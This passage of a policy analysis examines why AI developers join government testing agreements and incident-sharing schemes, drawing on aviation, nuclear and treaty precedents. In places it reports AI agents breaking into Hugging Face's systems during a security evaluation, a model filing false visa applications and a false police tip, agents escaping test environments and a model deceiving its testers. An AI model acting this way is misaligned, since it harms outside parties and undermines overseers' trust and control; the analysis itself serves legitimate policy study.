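A single company would find it hard to organise a competition like this. It could pay hundreds of people to attack its rivals' products, but the rivals might object, and customers would doubt a ranking that put the organiser first. However, the competition only partly supports the case for government agreements, because a private firm ran it and CAISI contributed to the method of analysis. CAISI also published the main findings for everyone, but it will receive data on the attacks, which could help it design better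 tests for companies that work with it.

### Testing the other explanations

The companies do benefit, but they could have signed for other reasons. The order in which they joined helps distinguish between these explanations.

| When they agreed | Company | What had recently changed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic | A federal reporting duty was in force, and California was close to passing an AI safety law |
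| May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Anthropic's hacking-capable Claude Mythos Preview had worried officials, and the White House was considering checks before release |
| August 2026 | Meta | President Trump had signed an order on testing, and the government had restricted two of Anthropic's models |

Fear of regulation would explain the 2024 agreements well. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, described how the Biden administration had begun using an emergency-powers law to make developers report their safety tests. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) connected the agreements to a wider push for rules, including a controversial California bill. The state's Assembly had passed the bill the day before the agreements were announced. A company that cooperated with a friendly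 federal institute could argue that stricter laws were unnecessary.

But the threat of regulation then receded. California's governor vetoed the bill a month later, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. CyberScoop reported that Britain's government had also backed away from its promise to regulate AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic still kept working with the institutes, and their closest work together came in summer 2025. Perhaps the companies were preparing for a stricter government later. But if fear of regulation had been their only motive, they would probably have offered less once the threat had passed. The help they got with testing explains this period better.

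It does much less to explain why Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed when they did. By September 2025 any developer could read what CAISI had done for OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic was encouraging others to join. Nearly eight months passed before CAISI announced another agreement. Meanwhile, American policy changed. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the White House was discussing an executive order to set up a working group on how to evaluate models before release. The three companies' agreements came a day after news of possible preclearance, which might require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

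One day is too short to negotiate such agreements, so the news did not cause them. The companies had probably been talking to officials for some time and could see the mood changing. Google DeepMind had worked with UK AISI since 2023, so its delay in Washington did not mean it saw no value in government testers.

Meta's case is the best evidence that pressure matters. On 23 June 2026, Singh reported for Reuters, citing the New York Times, that officials had been emailing Meta to ask it to submit its models. By then Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement. The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026) judged that, after that month's export control order against Anthropic, the invitation seemed more like the mildest of a range of measures than a courtesy. A Commerce Department spokesperson told Herald Business that approaching companies was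 a normal part of CAISI's work. Meta said it hoped to sign soon, and on 4 August it was among the companies that accepted the administration's new testing framework at the White House.

Another, more ordinary explanation for Meta's timing is that it launched a closed model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Anyone could download Meta's earlier Llama models, so a government could test them without an agreement, as the Network did in its pilot. With Muse Spark, officials had a new reason to ask for access just as they gained new ways to apply pressure. Meta may have needed only a few months to agree terms, but it is hard to believe that the treatment of Anthropic had no effect.

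The administration also made it easier for companies to agree to testing. On 21 May, Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier order because he disliked the text and did not want to hold back American companies. The order he signed on 2 June ruled out licensing, and its 30-day review was shorter than some in the industry had expected, according to PBS. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the order also promised to protect developers' confidential information and intellectual property.

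The threat made staying outside less attractive and the mild terms made joining less burdensome, but neither made the testing more useful. Outsiders also found it hard to judge the deal because the administration kept the framework secret. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Fortune reported in August 2026 that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House had still not published the text by 10 September. A small company that does not know which models the rules cover cannot tell whether it would gain by joining.

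Companies may have signed testing agreements to protect their releases, but a good relationship with CAISI gives them limited protection. OpenAI and Anthropic had let the US government test their models for longer than anyone else, yet both faced restrictions in June 2026. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before the company had to withdraw it, but Transformer found that the results had little influence on the decision. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), not CAISI, decides which models may enter the government's pre-release tests, according to the Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026).

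Federal contracts are another possible motive. MeriTalk's report on the May agreements mentions recent Pentagon deals with large technology companies. But Google and xAI had won Pentagon AI contracts in July 2025, ten months before they signed with CAISI, so they evidently did not need a testing agreement to sell to the government. Anthropic fits this explanation even less well. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to remove the company from military work, yet its agreement with CAISI continued. Anthropic may have wanted to keep its other federal customers, since agencies including the NSA kept working with it. Contracts may make companies more willing to cooperate, but their timing does not closely match that of the testing agreements.

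Reputation probably contributed too. Microsoft presented its agreements as a way to build public trust, and OpenAI and Anthropic publicised theirs. A government test is more convincing than a company's own assurance, at least when the government publishes the results. Transformer reports that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June 2026. This made the American agreements less useful as public proof of safety, but Meta still accepted testing two months later. UK AISI still publishes, so reputation is a more persuasive explanation in Britain.

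The idea that companies wanted a single contact in government has the weakest support. Lutnick gave CAISI this role when he set it up in June 2025, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, but no new company had an agreement with it until eleven months later. CAISI has also not been the only contact. When Amazon had concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models, it took them to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). A single contact might well appeal to companies if they could get one, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

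Britain offers the fairest test of whether the services themselves attract companies, because it has no law that makes American companies submit their models and no power to stop them from releasing a model in the United States. Yet they gave UK AISI some of the deepest access any government has had. They may have hoped for goodwill and public contracts, since Anthropic and OpenAI both signed memoranda with the British government in 2025 about using AI in public services. But those memoranda did not require them to work through a dozen vulnerability reports with UK AISI. Skilled testing seems to give companies a good reason to keep cooperating and to share more. The evidence that it brings in reluctant companies is much weaker, because the last American developers to join did so only when Washington was taking a harder line.

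### Europe's easier route to compliance

The European Union instead rewards developers of general-purpose AI with a recognised way to meet their legal duties under its AI Act. They can do so by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most powerful models. To follow it, they must assess severe risks and, with some exceptions, bring in qualified outside evaluators.

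Companies must obey the Act even if they refuse to sign the Code. Signatories can show that they comply by following the Code, and the European Commission promised them less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that don't sign have to prove compliance in their own way and can expect more questions. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, which can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

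More than twenty companies had signed by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected most strongly to the copyright provisions. Because it signed only that chapter, it has to show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

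A simpler path to compliance is an efficient reward to offer. It takes few of the regulator's resources, one company's use of it hardly reduces its value to the next, and the Commission can withhold it from companies that do not sign. This makes it closer to a club good than testers' time is. But it is valuable only because the Act applies to everyone who sells in Europe, which creates the compliance burden that signing reduces.

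Even with a law behind it, the European offer did not persuade everyone. Meta turned it down when the Commission's power to impose fines was still a year away, so refusing carried little immediate risk. But Meta accepted the American framework in August 2026. The American terms were voluntary and not public, whereas the European ones were public and tied to a statute. Meta may have preferred the lighter terms, or it may have cared more about good relations with its own government.

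xAI's partial signature shows the advantage of dividing an agreement into parts. It accepted the safety chapter while rejecting the others. Had the Commission required companies to sign everything or nothing, xAI might have made no safety commitments under the Code.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The companies also said they would work to stop their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways (The Straits Times, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls*, 2026). The Accord is voluntary,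 though Trump called it "morally binding".

The agreement originally had no deadlines. In early December, the six companies agreed to several with the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held an independent board committee meeting to review its compliance. The auditors still have no deadline for finishing their work. As of early November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News.

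The signatories received no testers, safety tools or incident data in return, and they have to hire their own auditors. Their rewards were political. They appeared with the president shortly after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems, and when 73% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Trump also repeated his support for building data centres quickly that day, but he had backed this before, and it helps any company that builds them, whether or not it signed.

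The companies probably hoped above all to avoid stricter rules. Basu describes the Accord as making self-regulation the US government's official response to the recent safety failures. But the text leaves room for future "laws or regulations", so signing does not guarantee that the companies will avoid them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start", whereas David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If the Accord does delay legislation, every developer will benefit, including Microsoft, which is not one of the six signatories but has separate testing agreements with CAISI and UK AISI.

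## Does access to others' incident reports attract members?

The White House Accord gave its signatories no incident data, although such data fits the definition of a club good better than almost anything else a safety regime could offer. A developer that learns how a rival's agent escaped from a test environment can check its own systems for the same fault. The club can give the report to every member and keep it from outsiders, unless someone leaks it. New members also bring their own reports, so the club becomes more useful as it grows.

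For the same reason, such a club is hard to start. The first member finds an empty archive, much like the first state to join in the ten-state example. Access to reports can also reward a company for joining while giving it little reason to report its own incidents. Every member contributed in the ten-state example, but a company can join a reporting club, read everything and report nothing. The club can't easily make access depend on reporting, since often only the company knows what incidents it has had.

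### Reading without writing

Economists studied this problem in the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging industries to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) for computer security. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each spend money to prevent a breach and pass on some fraction of what they learn. Each firm chooses its spending, x, to make this total as small as possible:

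P(x, θy) × L + x

Here y is the other firm's spending, θ is the fraction of the other firm's knowledge that it shares, L is the loss from a breach, and P is the chance of one. P falls as x or θy rises.

Suppose first that somebody can force both firms to share. In the simplest version of the model, a dollar's worth of shared knowledge protects a firm as well as a dollar of its own spending. If each firm would spend 10 on its own but has to share half of what it learns, each will spend only 6.67 and get the other 3.33 from its partner. Both are as safe as before for a third less money. In some other versions sharing makes firms safer, and in others it makes them slightly less safe because they cut their own spending so much, but it always lowers their total costs.

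If each firm decides how much to share, one can stop sharing and still receive half the benefit of its partner's spending. The partner has to go back to spending 10, so the firm that stopped needs to spend only 5. The partner now gets nothing for its reports, so it has no reason to keep writing them, and once it stops too, both firms go back to spending 10. Gordon and colleagues conclude that no sharing is the only stable outcome when firms choose freely. They reach this result without counting the damage a report might do to a firm's reputation or the help it might give a competitor.

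In a 2002 survey, about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it told an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC). People were still willing to join sharing schemes. InfraGard, a programme led by the FBI, grew from 277 members in October 2000 to more than 6,700 by February 2003.

Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member for the other members' actual losses, minus the losses expected if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount. A firm that kept a warning to itself would then pay for the losses this caused other members. But the club would have to measure every member's losses, and AI incidents often harm people outside the club. The paper mentions subsidies, insurance and regulation, which are simpler, but does not model them.

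Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* because their model includes customers' reactions. In the model, two competitors first decide how much to share and how much to invest in security, and then set prices. When customers know the firms are cooperating on security, they trust both firms more and buy more. Sharing by one firm can then encourage the other to share rather than free-ride.

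| Condition in the model | Effect on sharing | Does it hold for frontier developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers trust a firm more when its rival shares with it | Necessary for any sharing | Plausibly, since one company's accident can frighten customers away from AI in general |
| A leaked report costs the firm customers | Less | Yes |
| Firms are large | More | Yes |
| Products are close substitutes | More | Largely |
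| One firm commits to sharing before the other decides | More | It could |
| Shared knowledge lowers a rival's cost on each sale | Less | Possibly, if it makes safeguards cheaper to run |

In the model, firms have more reason to share when their products are close substitutes, which is surprising because fierce competitors might be expected to keep secrets. Sharing raises demand for the rival's product, so the rival can charge more, and price competition between them eases. This benefits the firms more than their customers. Even under favourable conditions, firms share less than would be best for society, and they never share everything.

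Frontier developers meet most of these conditions, so some voluntary sharing among them should be possible. However, the model assumes that firms report truthfully, which is the hardest part to check.

### Aviation, nuclear power and banking

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

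The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American pilots, started a reporting programme in May 1975 that offered a limited waiver of discipline to people who reported promptly. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains that many people were still reluctant to describe their mistakes to an authority that could punish them. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to collect the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

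NASA's analysts remove anything that could identify the person reporting. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents, crimes or pilots with another recent violation. The reporting system received about 400 reports a month at first, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and now generally receives more than 10,000. It has collected over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 safety alerts.

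Access to other people's reports explains almost none of pilots' willingness to report incidents to NASA. NASA publishes the lessons in a free newsletter and a searchable database, so pilots who never file a report can read them too. *Secret is safe*, an article from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, gives two motives for reporting: immunity from FAA enforcement and concern for safety. That immunity has value only because the FAA can suspend a pilot's licence. Like the EU's Code of Practice for AI, the immunity rewards people by easing a burden the law created.

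The nuclear industry also learned from an accident that followed a near miss. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators recovered. Eighteen months later the same kind of failure led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whose operators had not heard about the earlier event. American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979.

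INPO collects reports of trouble at its members' plants and circulates the lessons. Roughly every two years, it also sends a team that includes staff from other plants to inspect each plant and grade it from 1 (best) to 5. Chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting, so a bad grade is embarrassing. It can also raise a plant's insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting them.

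Every company that runs an American nuclear power plant belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), so nobody can compare members with outsiders. But outside pressure explains when companies formed INPO much better than the appeal of shared information does. They had run commercial reactors for two decades without such a body, and they created one within months of the Three Mile Island accident, which threatened to bring much heavier regulation. Shared reports probably make membership useful, but they are probably not the main reason companies joined.

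The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), which opened in 1999, is the closest example of a club that sells information. Banks and other financial firms pay for membership, can report attacks anonymously, and receive members-only warnings. Thousands of firms have joined. A small bank without its own security team has reason to want the warnings, even if it has few to share.

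Some of those firms joined under mild pressure. In November 2014 American bank regulators jointly recommended that institutions of all sizes take part, and a small bank is likely to listen to its supervisor. Still, access to information probably accounts for more of FS-ISAC's membership than of INPO's. FS-ISAC has also had the trouble Gordon and colleagues predicted. According to *Rethinking FS-ISAC* (2013), the centre's failure to encourage members to share had "seriously undermined" its purpose. The paper proposes adding an insurance option to membership to give members a reason to contribute.

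### What AI developers share with one another

The closest AI equivalent is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. At its launch, the Forum opened membership to companies that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and are willing to contribute to its work. These requirements are loose, and the Forum decides who meets them.

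Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary agreement that all six members signed in March 2025. They agreed to share information about flaws in models, such as prompts that defeat safeguards; threats, including details of people trying to steal or manipulate a model; and signs that a model has a dangerous capability, for example in biological weapons, hacking or acting autonomously.

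A year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that the Forum had used the arrangement to develop test data on biological and hacking risks. The Forum has not published how many reports each company contributed, so outsiders cannot tell whether a few members submit most of them.

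All six companies joined the Forum before the agreement existed, so access to the reports cannot have been their main reason for joining, although some may have hoped for it. The agreement did not quickly attract new members either. Fifteen months later, the Forum's executive director named the same six in testimony to Congress (Meserole, 2026). This is only weak evidence that the reports do not attract members, because the Forum may not have been looking for any. It has instead planned to try sharing with frontier developers outside the Forum, which would make the pool of reports larger but membership less valuable.

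Companies may find it easier to share information about a common threat than about their own mistakes. A company that reports an attempt to copy its model protects its business without admitting fault. *Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post that draws on a Bloomberg report, describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing methods for detecting Chinese attempts to copy their models in April 2026.

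In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. After this became known, developers soon found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). One report can therefore prompt other companies to look for a problem they did not know they had. But this news was public, so companies could learn from it without joining a safety regime.

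In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations led by Nvidia, proposed its own sharing scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), for confidential reports of incidents and near misses. Cawley (2026) noted in *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not in the alliance when it launched. If the two schemes don't exchange reports, each will lack some of the most useful reports. Muncaster (2026) writes in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that SAFE's backers also want to publish tests and guidance based on the reports where appropriate. Outsiders would then get much of the benefit.

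### Does compulsory reporting help or hurt?

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic told the US State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 false visa applications through the department's website during testing. The Philadelphia police had received another false submission, a tip about a murder. The next day the leaders of the White House's AI task force said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm.

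*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the mandate covers all AI companies. But the task force did not say how it would enforce the mandate, what the penalties would be, or how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. It also did not promise to share the reports with other developers, which is what would matter to a club that uses access to reports to attract members.

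A duty to report incidents could weaken or strengthen a club's offer, depending on who may read the reports. Suppose companies voluntarily report 20 incidents a year to a club that shares them only with its members, and a law then raises the total number of reports to 80. If the government publishes 70 and gives the club the rest, members see 10 reports that outsiders can't, half as many as before. If it publishes 30 and gives the club the rest, members see 50 that outsiders can't. If it publishes none and gives the club none, the law adds nothing to the club's pool of reports, and companies may become more cautious about what they volunteer.

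AI laws have so far contributed little to a shared pool of incident reports. Californian officials decided that the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules do not require developers to routinely share lessons from incidents with the rest of the industry.

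Experience in older industries suggests that voluntary reporting schemes can still be useful when the law already requires some reporting. US airlines must report accidents and certain serious incidents to federal investigators. Nuclear operators must report significant events to their regulator, which publishes the reports, and since 2022 banks have had 36 hours to notify regulators of a major computer incident. The voluntary schemes in all three industries continue, partly because they also collect reports of smaller problems.

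Reports of near misses may be the most valuable. A security specialist quoted by Muncaster points out that when an agent tests a boundary and fails to get through, nobody publishes it, yet companies running similar agents need to know. GovAI wants the law to cover near misses too, while the Frontier Model Forum would leave them mostly to voluntary channels. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that companies will share less if taking part in a forum can trigger a duty to report to regulators. The Forum's members would bear that duty, so they have an interest in the argument, but the pilots who distrusted the FAA in 1975 behaved much as the Forum expects companies to.

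The American requirement repeats the FAA's early mistake. The task force's co-chairs include the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court, and the task force told companies in its statement to cooperate fully with law enforcement but offered no protection to those that come forward. Fear of being caught may lead companies to report incidents that outsiders would have noticed anyway, but it is less likely to lead a developer to report a near miss that only it knows about.

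Compulsory reporting may be more useful for attracting states. A government that collects reports by law could share them with any other government that imposes the same duty on its own developers. Each could confirm this by reading the other's law, which is easier than checking whether a company has reported everything. A country with few developers would have few reports to share, but its companies and public services use foreign models and would benefit from early warnings.

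The signatories of the Paris Declaration have taken a small step towards such an exchange. According to the Dutch government, they committed to rapid alert systems and recognised the value of classifying incidents in the same way. Without a common classification, one country might treat an incident as minor when another considers it serious. But the signatories agreed only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help, and they did not make access to alerts depend on any safety commitment.

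### Liability, antitrust and secrecy

A company that reports its own mistake may give evidence to people who want to sue it. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits over sharing information about computer threats in the ways it permits. It also exempts such sharing from antitrust law and exempts what companies give the government from disclosure under public records laws. Congress set the Act to expire in September 2025 and at first extended it by only a few months, so it is a poor basis for a long-term scheme. The Act would probably cover a report about hackers attacking a model, but not one about a model that deceived its testers.

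GovAI proposes trying safe harbours that would protect companies that report incidents early and candidly. It would be sensible to limit this protection as aviation does. The FAA waives the penalty for an honest mistake but not for a crime, and a pilot's report does not stop an injured passenger from suing. An AI company could likewise avoid a fine for a fault it reported promptly but still have to compensate anyone it harmed.

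Antitrust law is a problem because the companies with the most useful reports are one another's main competitors. Gal-Or and Ghose find that coordinating on security benefits society only if the firms don't use their meetings to raise prices. The Forum therefore allows members to use shared information only for safety and security, such as building safeguards or designing evaluations. This limit can be hard to enforce because members may use what they learn to create training data that fixes a safety gap, and the same data might also make the model a better product.

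Concerns about confidentiality are harder to resolve by law. In 2003 a security firm cut its ties with CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting software flaws, after accusing it of passing the firm's findings to third parties. NASA avoids this kind of dispute by anonymising the reports it receives, which works because hundreds of thousands of people fly, maintain or direct aircraft. The Forum has only six members, so if one reported that its agent had broken into a well-known company during a test, the other five could probably guess which one it was.

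## What do older treaties show about attracting members with technical help?

AI developers agreed to share incident information less than two years ago, which is too recent to show whether access to that information attracts members. Governments have made similar offers since the 1950s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, came with help for peaceful nuclear projects. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, came with money and technology. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty gives members data from a worldwide network of sensors. Nearly every country has joined the NPT and the Montreal Protocol, but the test-ban treaty has never entered into force.

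### Nuclear help in exchange for restraint

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957, four years after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. Its job was to spread peaceful nuclear technology and to check that nobody used its help for weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, turned this into a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to exchanging equipment, materials and information.

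The IAEA provides much of this help through its technical cooperation programme. Brown and Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) reports that the programme spent $114 million on 890 projects in 2010, including training in cancer treatment in Latin America and physics textbooks in Macedonia. Developing countries had demanded a larger programme in the early 1970s to balance the inspections that the NPT had added to the agency's work. So the help may have mattered as much for keeping members content as for recruiting them.

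Most countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty early had no serious weapons programme to give up. Technical help does little to explain why the harder cases joined later. South Africa joined in 1991, after dismantling a small arsenal. Argentina followed in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, after civilian governments had replaced military ones and the two countries had begun inspecting each other's nuclear facilities. Elsewhere, American and Soviet pressure, alliances with a nuclear power and the wish to see neighbours bound by the same rules gave governments reasons to join, though India, Pakistan and Israel never did.

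Countries outside the NPT could also get much of the help. The IAEA has supported 166 projects in Pakistan, which has not joined the treaty, since 1973, because a country can belong to the agency without joining the NPT. Trade in reactors and fuel was easier to withhold. The United States has long made civil nuclear cooperation conditional on non-proliferation and safety standards, according to *The US Role in Global Nuclear Energy Market* in Issues in Science and Technology. From 1978, American law barred this cooperation with any country that was not a recognised nuclear weapons state unless it opened all its nuclear facilities to inspection.

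India was the most important country that this rule shut out, and it still refused to join. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) criticised President Bush's promise to change the law for India, warning that it would harm American non-proliferation aims. Congress changed the law anyway, and in 2008 the main supplier countries exempted India from their own ban. After thirty years, India got the trade without signing the treaty. Countries deciding whether to join a future regime may conclude that holding out can work.

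### Did peaceful help spread the bomb?

Giving a country technology in return for a promise of restraint may make it better able to break that promise. Fuhrmann (2009) tested this in *Spreading Temptation*, using more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. The pattern held even for help that seems harmless, such as training scientists. Fuhrmann also included short case studies of India and Pakistan, and concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

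Brown and Kaplow asked the same question about the IAEA's own projects. They estimated the chance that each country had an active weapons programme in each year from 1972 to 2000. They focused on fuel-cycle projects, such as finding and processing uranium or designing and running reactors. They controlled for a country's wealth, its military disputes, whether it had a nuclear-armed rival, and its general interest in nuclear technology.

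Countries with more fuel-cycle projects were more likely to have weapons programmes. For a typical country, going from the average of 0.7 projects to 4.1 raised the estimated yearly chance of having a weapons programme about fivefold, from 0.14% to 0.75%. For a country with Iran's characteristics in 2000, the same increase in projects added 12 percentage points.

A country that already wants a bomb might ask for help with uranium projects, so the ambition could explain the help. Brown and Kaplow therefore checked which came first. They found that higher levels of fuel-cycle help preceded the start of weapons programmes, even when they measured the help three years earlier, though that evidence was weaker. They found no such pattern for decisions to continue an existing programme. They think that help encourages some countries to start programmes and that countries with programmes also seek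 help.

Some cases reflect badly on the IAEA. A former inspector said that all the uranium in Pakistan's weapons programme came from sources that technical cooperation had developed. North Korea received about $400,000 for uranium prospecting and exploration between 1987 and 1994.

Several scholars have disputed the general conclusion. In *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied to Fuhrmann's article. Kroenig's own research focuses on a narrower kind of help, such as weapon designs, weapons-grade material, and plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Hymans (2011) used the case of Yugoslavia to argue that civil cooperation can hold back a developing country's capacity to build weapons.

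Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) is the fullest reply to the concern that nuclear energy programmes lead to weapons. It finds that countries generating nuclear electricity, or building reactors to do so, were not significantly more likely to seek weapons. Among countries with weapons programmes, those with nuclear energy were not significantly more likely to succeed. Miller accepts that reactors make a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that they also make it politically harder. Intelligence agencies can watch foreign purchases and visible sites, and a country that depends on imported nuclear technology has more to lose from sanctions.

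These results conflict less than they seem to, because Fuhrmann counted agreements, Brown and Kaplow counted IAEA projects, and Miller looked at electricity programmes. Help with uranium could raise the risk while a large, closely inspected power programme kept it low. But Fuhrmann's broadest claim, that even innocuous help is dangerous, looks less well supported. Once Brown and Kaplow accounted for IAEA projects, agreements between pairs of countries no longer predicted weapons programmes. However, their data start 22 years later than Fuhrmann's, and they did not test the claim about countries under threat.

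Regimes should sort technical help by what a recipient could do with it. Fuel-cycle work made up less than 6% of the IAEA's project spending in 2010, so the agency could have dropped it and still provided almost all of its help. An AI safety regime could offer every member training and test software while restricting tools that defeat a model's safeguards.

Someone has to screen technical aid projects for proliferation risk, and the IAEA did this badly. Brown and Kaplow report that American officials flagged 1,565 projects as possible proliferation risks between 1998 and 2006, and that only 3% came with any description beyond a title. Staff whose job is to deliver benefits have little reason to look for problems, and the members receiving the benefits have even less.

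### Money and trade bans in the Montreal Protocol

In the 1980s, the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that manufacturers used in refrigerators, insulating foam and electronics factories were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required rich countries to halve their use and production of the main CFCs by 1998, and members later tightened this to a complete phase-out by the end of 1995. Developing countries that used few CFCs got ten extra years.

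Members of the Montreal Protocol used both offers and threats, according to OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). In London in 1990, they agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries the extra cost of complying, such as converting a factory to another chemical. The first budget was $160 million for three years, with another $80 million to cover India and China. The Fund also paid for training and technical advice. Its payments had reached $3.63 billion by 2021, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Polluting the Protocol* (2024).

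The penalty was a ban on trade with countries outside the agreement. Members stopped importing the main CFCs from outsiders in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also agreed to ban imports of products containing CFCs, including refrigerators and car air conditioners. The 1987 text raised the possibility of also banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, which would have covered many electronic products.

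Very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined the Montreal Protocol before the London meeting. China ratified the London terms in June 1991, and India and South Korea joined in 1992. By 1997 the Protocol had 163 members.

The timing suggests that money, more than the trade ban, brought China and India into the Montreal Protocol. The ban had been in the text since 1987, yet both countries stayed out, as they had said they would, until rich countries promised to pay. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, also credits the Fund and the technology transfer arrangements. But the trade ban was only starting to take effect in those same years, so the dates alone cannot show which mattered more.

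Zhao and Ortolano's *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* reconstructs China's internal debate over joining the Montreal Protocol, partly from interviews with officials. The State Planning Commission opposed joining because it thought China lacked the money and skills to replace CFCs. The Ministry of Chemical Industry feared that new factories would have to close. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised refrigerator makers, wanted to join because members would otherwise refuse Chinese refrigerators made with CFCs. They eventually agreed that China would not sign until the Protocol guaranteed financial and technical aid.

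Zhao and Ortolano call the Fund the "dominant incentive", but their account suggests the trade ban mattered more than that phrase implies, since they also describe the ministries weighing the decision as preoccupied with trade. The ban gave one powerful ministry a reason to argue for joining, and the money overcame the other ministries' objections. Without the ban, China might have asked for more money or not negotiated at all.

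In South Korea, the threat to trade seems to have mattered more. The country's production of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, so it could probably soon have supplied itself. Early estimates put the cost of switching far above what the Fund was likely to pay. But South Korea exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the Protocol threatened its access to American and European markets.

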